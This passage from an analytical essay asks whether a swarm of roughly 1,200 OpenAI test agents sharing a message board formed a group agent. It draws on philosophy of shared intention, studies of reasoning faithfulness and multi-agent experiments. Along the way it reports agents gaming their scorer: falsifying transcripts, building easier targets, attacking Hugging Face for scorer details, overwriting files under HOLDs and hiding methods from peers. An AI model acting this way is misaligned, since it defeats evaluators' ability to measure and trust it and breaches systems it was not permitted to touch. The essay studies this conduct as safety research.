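A commenter under the post offered the simpler explanation that agents helped others because the others might help them in return. The commenter argued that training rewards a model for completing its own task, so cooperation more likely comes from self-interest than from a sense of belonging. The post's author agreed that some of the evidence points this way. One agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the "collective may yield generic route if someone frees time".

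However, that agent was not quite trading, because it had no agreement with the peer and expected any benefit to come from the whole group. Wijk and colleagues describe open exchanges, in which one agent offered help on condition that another did the same, as "a very small minority" of the activity on the board. This doesn't rule out trading as an explanation, since people also trade favours without stating terms. A bigger problem is that some agents helped just before they stopped running, when no one could repay them.

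Those last favours don't prove that the agents identified with a swarm either. Many of the helpers thought they had already failed, and others may have been following a habit from their collaboration training, which wouldn't require a group identity or any hope of help in return. One agent reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair because the others had their own tasks and deadlines.

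The two hypotheses make different predictions. If agents were exchanging favours, they should have preferred to help agents that had helped them before, and become less generous as their budgets ran out. If a group identity motivated them, they should have helped strangers about as readily as past helpers, and kept doing so until the end. To test this, researchers would need a record of who helped whom, each helper's remaining budget, and whether it believed it could still pass.

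To find out whether the word "swarm" affected the agents' conduct, researchers would also need to know when each agent first read it. The transcripts mostly preserve the order in which an agent read and wrote things, so researchers could compare its conduct before and after it read the word. They would then need to compare that agent with others that had read just as many messages without the word, because the agents that spent the most time on the board would probably have read the word more often and helped more even if the word had no effect.

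An experiment would show more clearly whether calling a group of agents a "swarm" can change how they behave. Researchers could show new agents versions of a harmless message board that differ only in whether the messages call the group a "swarm", a "team" or "other users". They would have to use a different model from the one behind most of the July activity, which OpenAI has locked away, so the results would not show whether the label changed the agents' behavior in July.

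## What a group needs in order to count as an agent

Calling OpenAI's agents a swarm could mean that the group behaved in an orderly way, as a flock does. It could also mean that the agents intended to act together, like two people painting a house, or that the group was itself an agent with its own aims and beliefs, as many people take a company to be. These claims need different evidence. Starlings can form an orderly flock although no bird plans one. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. They act jointly but do not create a further agent, because the individual villagers still make the decisions.

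Few people dispute that the message board had some order, since agents copied one another's conventions and divided up work. The other two claims are harder to judge. Philosophers have worked out what each would require of human groups, but they mostly considered pairs of friends or large institutions.

### Intending that "we" do something

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman considers strangers who walk alongside each other on a crowded pavement without colliding. They watch each other and adjust, but they are not walking together. Bratman thinks this is because they lack a particular set of linked plans.

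People usually make plans before they know all the details. Someone who decides to visit a sister in Boston next month has a reason to buy a plane ticket now and can work out the journey from the airport later. Bratman builds shared intention out of such individual plans. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

1. Each intends that the two of them go, and not merely to go.
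2. Each intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of the car.
3. Each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and intends that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman means these conditions to be enough for a shared intention, but allows that something else could also be enough. The travellers don't need to think these complicated thoughts consciously, as long as they tend to keep track of each other's part and notice when they have let the other down. The account can therefore be applied to programs, because an observer can look for the same tendencies without first deciding whether a program has conscious intentions.

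Some exchanges between OpenAI's agents come close. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE[big] found that it and another agent had started on the same technical problem. It proposed which parts each should take and asked the other not to duplicate work, as people do to make their plans fit together. That afternoon an agent called DUPB, which had not yet seen its own flag, asked whether it could use a new method for falsifying transcripts. The method's author, GSTX[big], said yes but warned that a failed attempt might "poison" DUPB, and suggested a harmless test first. In this exchange, which Wijk and colleagues reproduce, GSTX[big] fitted its advice to DUPB's situation, much as Bratman's travellers respond to each other.

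The rush to attack Hugging Face is a worse fit. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted information about the scorer, and far fewer mentioned helping peers. Bratman accepts that people can share an intention for different reasons, but they must intend that "we" get something, not just want the same thing. Every shopper at a sale wants a bargain, but most don't intend that the others get one too. An agent that wanted to learn about the scorer would probably have kept looking if any one of the other 700 had dropped out, so the fourth condition fails for most pairs of attackers. Bratman leaves larger groups aside, and a looser version of the condition might suit them better. For example, an agent might have stayed only as long as many others did.

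### Promises and rebukes

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that interlocking plans leave out the obligations people take for granted when they act together. In Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Marta and José are walking to the bank when José stops. Marta can demand an explanation and tell José off, while a passer-by who saw this could not obviously do either. If José wants to go home, he should get Marta's agreement and not simply announce that he is leaving. Gilbert adds that they might both privately not want to reach the bank. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway, and José to complain about a sore knee. They are still walking to the bank together, so their common goal cannot be made up of their personal goals.

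Gilbert explains this by joint commitment. Two people become jointly committed when each openly shows that they are ready to commit with the other, and both know this. They must then act, as far as they can, as a single body with the goal they committed to, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. A group can also commit itself to following one member's decisions. The members need not know one another, so the account could in principle cover a message board full of strangers.

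Bratman agrees that people who act together often owe each other something, but thinks the obligation comes from something like a promise and is not part of every shared intention. Immoral projects are a difficult case for Gilbert, since it seems odd that anyone could be obliged to continue with one. She replies that the obligation isn't a moral one, so two burglars can have the standing to hold each other to the plan even though neither ought to do so.

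What happened with KAM1196A, the agent that tried to postpone its promised experiment, closely resembles Marta and José's walk. When another agent held it to its promise, KAM1196A decided, "We'll honor." It did not treat its promise as a forecast it could revise. The other agent wrote as if it were entitled to insist. In another case, an agent noticed that many others were ignoring a HOLD but decided to keep respecting it.

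The board as a whole, however, shows little sign of a joint commitment. A HOLD addressed to everyone cannot bind agents that never accepted it, so an agent that overwrote a file under a HOLD may have broken no commitment. The owner of one overwritten file reasoned that the culprit must be reckless or malicious, but this doesn't show that the two had an agreement, since people also condemn burglars with whom they have none. Agent 49903, which first proposed the experiments on the scorer, dropped its own experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of doing harm. The agent made that decision by itself, and the investigators mention no promise that it broke.

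So a few agents probably acted together in Bratman's sense, and a few more in Gilbert's, but the 1,200 as a whole did so in neither sense. Even where agents did act together, the group may not have been an agent. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) distinguishes two ways to share an intention. Several individuals might share one intention as siblings share a parent, or the intention might belong to a larger subject that the individuals make up. There is a new agent only in the second case.

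### When a majority contradicts itself

Why would anyone believe in such a larger subject? One reason comes from a puzzle about voting, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents must decide whether to back up their notes. They agree that a backup is worthwhile only if their machines are going to restart tonight and copies stored elsewhere would survive the restart. They vote as follows:

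| | Will the machines restart? | Would copies survive? | Both, so back up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's views are consistent, but the team's majority votes are not. A majority holds that the first condition is met, a majority holds that the second is met, and a majority holds that they are not both met. No one could act on all three results.

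The team could vote only on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow. It would then make the backup, although two of its three members think it should not. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and skip the backup, but then it would have to reject a condition that most members accept. With three conditions, the team can accept a conclusion that no member believes. This happens if the members vote yes/yes/no, yes/no/yes and no/yes/yes, because each condition then passes by two votes to one.

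The puzzle came out of the study of courts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used improper evidence or someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the complaint about evidence, another accepts only the complaint about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

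A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty, as List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved. They considered rules that can handle any consistent views the members may have, give each member equal weight, and apply the same test to every proposition, looking only at what members think of that proposition. No such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views. The backup vote shows why. Let $P$ mean that the machines will restart and $Q$ that copies would survive. Then

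$$P, \qquad Q, \qquad \neg(P \land Q)$$

have two supporters each: A and B for the first, A and C for the second, B and C for the third. A rule that treats members and propositions alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them means holding that the machines will not restart, that copies would not survive, and that both things will nevertheless happen, which is a contradiction too.

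To stay consistent, a group has to give something up. It can let certain questions settle others, let one member decide, or leave some questions open. If the conditions settle the conclusion, asking members about the backup isn't enough to work out the group's view of it. One would need to know their views on the conditions and the procedure that combines them. List takes this to support the claim that a group's attitudes can differ in kind from a summary of its members' attitudes.

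Some philosophers object that the argument does not account for members' ability to foresee what the procedure will do. If Agent B opposes the backup and the team votes only on the conditions, B can block the backup by voting against the restart, even while believing that the restart will happen. B's tactics explain that result, and attributing a "view" to the team adds nothing. The objection is strong in such cases but weaker where members report honestly, as OpenAI's agents usually seem to have done with technical findings.

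The board as a whole had no procedure for reaching a view, which is a bigger difficulty in applying the argument to the agents. Early on, agents suggested that low memory caused the machine resets. Others then reported resets on machines with plenty of memory, and the idea lost support as individual agents changed their minds, but the old messages stayed on the board and no group decision replaced them. The famous mistake about the scorer is not evidence of a group belief either, because so many agents individually believed it.

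PHASEONE[big] could have kept the group consistent by deciding everything alone, but the plans would then have been its own rather than the group's. Most assignments actually came from other agents. The closest thing to a group procedure was the veto, under which a proposal stood unless someone objected. In the backup example, every column has at least one "no", so a veto rule would avoid contradiction by approving nothing and leaving all three questions unsettled.

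### Explaining a group by its aims

List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, so animals, robots and firms may all qualify.

List judges whether a group meets the conditions by looking at how social scientists explain what groups do. Economists treat a firm as something that pursues profit, and scholars of the Cold War treat the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If nobody can explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one, much as physicists believe in gravity because they cannot explain falling bodies without it. The people on a street at a given moment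 do not qualify on this basis, because attributing beliefs and goals to the crowd would not help anyone understand them better.

List describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence with social "hardware". Agency can run on a brain, on a computer, or on people who follow an organisation's procedures. List treats companies and robots as separate cases, mainly to ask who is responsible for what they do. List also observes that researchers on multi-agent systems seldom ask whether the whole system becomes an agent. A group of AI agents would have the structure of a company, with computers in place of the employees. The discursive dilemma would then apply to the group as it does to a committee. The dilemma would not apply to an AI system and its designers, because the designers create the system but are not parts of it.

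Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's more relaxed test, which List quotes, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" counts as having beliefs and goals. Taking this stance means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has goals and will do what it thinks will achieve them. This works for people and chess computers, but not for volcanoes. List considers successful prediction good evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thinks being predictable in this way is all it takes to be an agent.

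On the evening of 10 July, an observer could have treated the whole board as one agent that wanted to know how the scorer worked. This would have predicted the agents' behavior well the next day, when they abandoned other projects as soon as one of them found a way to read files at Hugging Face. But the observer could have made the same prediction by assuming that each agent read the board and wanted to know how the scorer worked. Choosing between these descriptions requires cases where their predictions differ.

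Those cases mostly support the second observer's view. A single agent would have little reason to overwrite its own work or break its own HOLD. It would not hide things from itself either, yet one agent saw the swarm as a possible nuisance and considered keeping a method off the board until it had finished using it, "to avoid swarm and service patch".

List rightly warns that internal conflict does not stop a group from being an agent. Departments of a company duplicate one another's projects and hoard information, and people still explain the company's conduct by its aims. But a company has directors, contracts and accounts that determine which acts count as its own. On OpenAI's server, any agent could write GO, and nothing determined whether that agent spoke for any of the others. This is stronger evidence than their quarrels against the group being a single agent.

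Projects such as the monitoring of resets passed from one agent to another, so the history of the board explains things that the history of one agent cannot. This doesn't show that the board wanted anything. A traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. An engineer has to study the whole jam to understand why, but doesn't conclude from this that the jam has a goal.

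Small teams have a better claim to count as agents. When one team lost the shared file it was guarding, agent D noted support within the team for waiting, "but consensus GO", and restored the file after nobody objected. In this case, D acted on what it took to be the team's position even though opinions in the team differed. A company works similarly on a much larger scale. But the team was tiny and short-lived, and it is uncertain how much its aims would help predict its behaviour beyond what D's aims already predict.

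### Thinking with a shared record

A group can also work something out together without being an agent. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins made this case in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), after studying how the crew of a US Navy ship found its position near land. Some sailors measured the directions of landmarks, another recorded them in a log, and another drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. No sailor did the whole calculation, and part of it took place on paper, so Hutchins treated the crew and its instruments together as the system that did the thinking. This approach is called distributed cognition.

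Contraptions describes the agents' board in a similar way. One agent writes down a hypothesis, a second changes its search in response, a third summarises the results, and a fourth starts from the summary without repeating the work. If the group is a single thinker, these posts are its memory rather than messages between separate thinkers.

The experiment that revealed part of the scorer's command fits this description well. A dozen or more agents seem to have offered suggestions, files or corrections to URI23816B, which had stopped running by the time the answer reached the board. Later agents could use the result even if every agent that had worked on the problem had stopped running. Distributed cognition explains this better than Bratman's or Gilbert's accounts because it concerns where the information was and how it changed, rather than what anyone intended.

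It also sets a low bar, which a library and its readers, or a hospital ward and its charts, would meet as easily as OpenAI's agents. A system can compute a ship's position without having the goal of reaching a destination. The shared record on OpenAI's server stored errors as reliably as discoveries, so even a very good collective memory would not have made the group's conclusions sound.

### What the agents' written reasoning can show

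Much of the evidence about what agents intended comes from the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. Newport thinks this text is a poor guide, partly because models sometimes invent their explanations. Models are also trained on many stories about AI escaping human control, and research suggests that they are more likely to write in that style when the prompt mentions that they are AI. Newport concludes that presenting selected passages as signs of a single, malicious mind "borders on research malpractice."

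Experiments support the concern about invented explanations. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These experiments show that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, though they used single questions and much older models than the ones OpenAI was testing.

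Text can leave things out and still have an effect. Newport's own explanation is that such models perform better because writing lets them store intermediate results and use them in later steps. If that is right, at least some of the text must influence what follows. Contraptions proposes testing which parts do by changing what an agent has written, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether the agent opens different files, uses different tools or works with other agents differently. If replacing a passage with "working on it" changed none of this, the passage was not influencing the agent's behavior.

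Anthropic researchers ran a simple form of this test in 2023. They cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, and larger models generally relied less on what they had written. An agent that works for days may rely on its text more than those models did, since it has no other memory of earlier steps. Nobody has published such a test on the agents from July. The closest evidence is the agent that attacked only after another wrote GO, but nobody reran it without the message, and the change was in a message it received rather than in its own reasoning.

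A passage can also affect behaviour and still be false. Contraptions takes its example from Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Reason", in which a robot decides that its power station's energy converter is a god. The robot runs the station perfectly because it believes it is serving this "Master". Talk of a "collective" could similarly have led OpenAI's agents to share files and accept risks, even if they formed no collective in any sense that Gilbert or List would recognise.

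To test Gilbert's explanation for KAM1196A, researchers could restart copies of a similar agent just before its decision. Some copies would keep both the promise and the earlier sentence "We should obey collective", while others would lose one of the two. If the copies backed out only when they lost the promise, that would support Gilbert's explanation. If they backed out only when they lost the sentence, the agent's view of itself as part of a collective would matter more.

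Without such tests, the best available check is whether agents went on to do what they wrote. The result varies with the kind of statement. Agent 49903 wrote that its experiment was too risky and then deleted it. Many agents wrote that they doubted whether the attack was ethical and then joined it, so an observer could infer very little from those doubts about what an agent would do next. Wijk and colleagues also looked for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. But that search could only find agents that wrote the plan down, and the investigators could not rule out that the model doing the searching misled them.

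The messages on the board are firmer evidence than the reasoning, because other agents read them and responded. KAM1196A made its promise publicly, and another agent publicly demanded that it keep its word, whatever either had reasoned beforehand. This fits Gilbert's account, in which people commit themselves by what they openly express. Bratman's account requires evidence of intentions, and conduct can provide some of it, as when GSTX[big] warned DUPB about a risk to DUPB's own score. The evidence for a consensus in the team that shared a file is weaker, since one of the main signs of it is a line in D's reasoning.

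## Whether communication adds anything to running many copies

A group of agents doesn't need shared intentions to get more done than its members could separately. It may be enough that one agent can use what another has found. Suppose a task requires three discoveries, and any given agent has a 10% chance of making each one. A single agent makes all three with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. If 100 agents work in isolation, the probability that at least one of them makes all three is

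$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 0.095$$

Now let the 100 agents post their discoveries where all of them can read them. Each discovery needs only one finder, and it can be a different agent each time. The probability that the group has all three is

$$(1-0.9^{100})^3\approx 0.9999$$

The isolated agents would usually fail, while the agents with a shared store would almost always succeed, without needing a leader, a common purpose or a group mind. A company could succeed as often by running about 9,400 isolated agents, but on average only nine of them would have the full answer, compared with all 100 agents using a shared store.

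### Shared blind spots

This calculation assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model. If a discovery depends on an idea that the model never has, all 100 copies will miss it. Let $b$ be the probability that a given discovery is beyond every copy. To keep each agent's overall chance at 10%, an agent must make a discovery that is within reach with probability $0.1/(1-b)$. The probability that the group has all three is then

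$$(1-b)^3\left[1-\left(1-\frac{0.1}{1-b}\right)^{100}\right]^3$$

| Chance that a discovery is beyond every copy | 100 isolated agents | 100 agents that pool |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.9999 |
| 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.512 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If one discovery in five is beyond the model, the group's chance of success falls by almost half. Adding agents would hardly help, because the factor $(1-b)^3$ doesn't depend on how many there are. In the last row, all the copies make the same discoveries, so 100 of them do no better than one. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems face a similar problem when backups share a flaw with the original.

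Nobody has measured $b$ for OpenAI's agents, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, but copies of a single model probably share even more errors than these different models did.

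The same researchers simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%, so applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances at an interview.

It is less certain how similar models are when a question has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how close the responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical responses. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

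In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request will look alike because they share a topic and a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses.

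When 15 models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. The others included dozens of rarer comparisons, and a group that pools its ideas needs only one member to think of an unusual one. However, most of the rare metaphors came from five models that often listed several in one response, so a group of copies of one model might have fewer to choose from.

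### Getting a fact from one agent to the rest

The worked example also assumes that an agent recognises its discovery as important, passes it on, and is believed. Anthropic tested this assumption with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that only one agent or another knew, taken together, favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

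A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Between them, the agents had every fact they needed and a channel for sharing them, but they based their choices mostly on the facts they all already had, as human groups often do.

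OpenAI's agents seem to have shared their findings more readily, yet many of them still agreed on something false about the scorer.

### Anthropic's forum experiment

The most direct comparison between agents with and without a channel is Anthropic's experiment on software vulnerabilities, which it published in August 2026. The 45 agents with a forum could search anywhere in the 15 projects. For comparison, Anthropic ran the same models in the usual way, with isolated agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. It measured the cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The results for Claude Mythos Preview were:

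| | Isolated agents | Agents with a forum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 310,000 | about 100,000 |
| Where they searched | Assigned parts of the core code | Anywhere in the projects |

The group with a forum found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities while using about four times as many tokens. A group running another model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 41.

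These totals exaggerate the effect of communication. About half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside the core code, in places Anthropic had not told the isolated agents to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability when only the core code is counted. By a rough calculation, the forum still used slightly fewer, about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability, even though that figure includes all the tokens the group used searching elsewhere.

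The agents with a forum found many more vulnerabilities in total, but they missed nine of the 21 that the isolated agents found. They searched wherever they expected to find the most, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. The isolated agents had assigned locations, so they looked in places that the group might have passed over. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible would therefore do well to use both methods.

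The experiment cannot show how much the forum contributed, because the two sets of agents also differed in where they could search and how long they ran. To separate these effects, Anthropic would need a third set of 45 agents with the same prompt, budget and freedom to search but no forum. If they found nearly as many vulnerabilities, the freedom to choose where to look would explain most of the difference. If they kept finding the same vulnerabilities as one another, the forum's main benefit would be preventing duplicate work.

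Searching for vulnerabilities also suits a group, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Anthropic expects specialisation and coordination to become more effective than isolated search, but notes that agents have much more difficulty when their work depends on one another's.

### Teams on a fixed budget

Adding agents usually adds computing power as well, so a team may do better simply because it has more to spend. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, whose equations for the agent loop appear near the start, controlled for this. They gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total budget, and tested nine models on six kinds of task, 260 combinations in all. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The averages for each arrangement were:

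| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns of reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Team with no contact | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peers that discuss the task | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator, with some contact between subagents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Peers that could communicate did much better than agents with no contact, but only about one percentage point better than a single agent with the whole budget. On these tasks, communication mostly made up for what was lost by dividing the work.

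The teams with no contact also faced a harder test than the isolated agents in the worked example. A program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's correct answer could get lost among the others' mistakes. Picking the best output might have narrowed the gap.

The results behind the averages varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where one agent could read the news while another read company filings, teams with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than single agents, and peers that discussed the task did 74.5% better. Teams whose agents didn't communicate still did 57% better, so most of the improvement came from splitting up the work rather than from communication.

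In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

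Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of discussion turns rises roughly as $(n+0.5)^{1.724}$ for $n$ agents, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams building web applications, where the tokens used per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), in which the engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

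Neither result extends directly to 1,200 agents. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine, and the peer agents in their study debated in rounds, whereas OpenAI's agents could ignore most of what was on the board. A shared store avoids some of the overhead of discussion because an agent can write something once for whoever needs it.

There is some evidence that a shared notebook helps agents. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, describes a 2025 study by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planning travel recorded what they had learned in a shared notebook and read it before proposing anything. With the notebook and an orchestrator, the agents produced an acceptable plan 25% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. The notebook reduced errors from invented details by 18%, and the orchestrator reduced them by a further 13.5% in the areas it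 targeted. But the single agent seems to have had no notebook, so some of the benefit may come from writing things down rather than sharing them.

The evidence on debate between copies is mixed. Meiklejohn reports that Du and colleagues found that copies of a model gave better answers after reading and responding to one another's reasoning. But Kim and colleagues cite later work by Smit and colleagues, in which debate did not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking its most common answer.

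### Order without messages

Agents can also coordinate without sending any messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent chose a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

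The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose there are ten agents and the total is 10 too low. If every agent raises its guess by 5, the total rises by 50 and is now 40 too high. If they all respond the same way again, the total may keep swinging past the target. The group does better if some agents adjust their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

Riedl wanted to know whether the group had a pattern that its members, taken one at a time, did not reveal. Two coin tosses illustrate the idea. One toss alone gives no clue to whether the two will match, but both together settle it. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. One of Riedl's tests for it is

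$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $S$ is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess provides separately. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data to see whether chance could explain them.

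Riedl tested 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality, and some received a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but only the groups with the extra instruction combined stable, distinct roles with behaviour clearly aligned with the goal.

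Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the main test at the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce, so the case for synergy depends on combining results from many groups. The extra instruction did not significantly change how often groups won. A group can therefore become measurably more organised without getting better at its task.

The result also makes it harder to explain order on a message board. Agents that respond to the same signal can take on complementary roles without exchanging messages, and Anthropic's agents even colluded on prices when they could see only public listings. Finding complementary roles among OpenAI's agents would therefore not be enough to prove that their messages created those roles.

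### Moltbook, a forum with little conversation

Agents can also share a busy channel but hardly coordinate. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents to post on while people mostly watched. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers its first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Posts that received a comment typically got the first one within 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of others. When one agent had replied to another, the other had replied back in only about 20% of cases.

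Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook after it had grown to more than two million registered agents and reached a similar conclusion. Agents barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No lasting leaders appeared, and the agents did not agree on who was influential.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that Moltbook shares many statistical regularities with human communities. Holtz found some of these too, including that a chain of about three replies connected most pairs of agents. But networks can have short chains and a few very active members even when nobody is having a conversation. The lack of replies is better evidence on whether the agents were responding to one another.

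Some of the activity that looked collective may have come from people. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a study that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from the agents' own activity and found that people had started many of the viral trends.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that a channel leads to coordination when agents share a task that matters to the outcome. This may explain why OpenAI's agents got so much more use out of a list of folder names than Moltbook's agents got from their channel. Moltbook's agents had nothing in particular to accomplish together. OpenAI's agents had different targets but the same scorer, so information about the scorer was useful to nearly all of them.

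That is plausible, but the two cases differ in other ways. OpenAI had trained its internal model to collaborate, and nearly all the agents on its board ran on that model. Moltbook's agents belonged to many people, who could give them their own instructions.

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, a shared task and channel were not enough to make agents coordinate well, and how well they did depended heavily on the model. Each group had 12 hours to build one fantasy game, using a forum and a shared store of code. The 80-agent groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Naming a chief executive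 or prescribing roles made little difference, and all the games were poor.

Agents that share a forum can still choose similar projects. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could translate its own code. The agents could have warned one another about problems, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

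### The missing comparison for OpenAI's board

The experiments on the scorer best support Wijk and colleagues' judgement that OpenAI's agents achieved things together that one agent probably could not. In the worked example, running more isolated agents could make up for the lack of a channel. But each agent in ExploitGym had stopped running by the time its scorer started, so 10,000 isolated agents would have been no more likely than one to use what their experiments revealed.

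Some agents volunteered to take down their own target programs. A volunteer that could not restore its target would almost certainly fail its task, but the channel made these experiments worthwhile for the group because other agents could learn from them.

The board's contribution to other milestones is less clear. Several agents had found ways to falsify their transcripts before one method spread on the board. Agents also built easier versions of many target programs, but Wijk and colleagues never saw an agent get the test to use one.

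In making this judgement, the investigators also compared what happened on the board with what they think a lone agent could have done, because they had no isolated group to examine. OpenAI selected most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. Tens of thousands of other agents took the same test without joining, but they would make a poor comparison because the agents that joined usually had impossible tasks. That difference might explain how they behaved even if the messages had no effect.

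A fair test would assign the same harmless tasks at random to four arrangements with equal total budgets:

- isolated agents that never see one another's work;
- isolated agents whose notes a program periodically combines and gives back to all of them;
- agents with a live message board;
- a single agent with the whole budget.

If combined notes worked about as well as the live board, pooling would explain nearly all the benefit. If the live board did much better, requests, assignments and promises must have added something. If the single agent did as well as the live board, neither pooling nor these exchanges would have been necessary. In each of the first three arrangements, researchers could also plant the same harmless false claim in one agent's notes and count how many agents came to rely on it.

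## What distributed-computing theory says about groups of agents

Engineers sometimes test a computer system's reliability by making one part send false information and seeing whether the other parts accept it. Such tests matter most in distributed systems, in which separate computers or programs work together by exchanging messages or sharing storage. Researchers have spent decades proving what these systems can and cannot do when some parts are slow, break down or contradict one another. If OpenAI's agents were ordinary software exchanging data, those results should apply to them too.

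Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that teams of agents closely resemble networked computers. In both, the members have only partial information, work at the same time, communicate through messages and sometimes fail. Distributed-computing theory should therefore predict where teams of agents run into trouble.

### Two agents and one file

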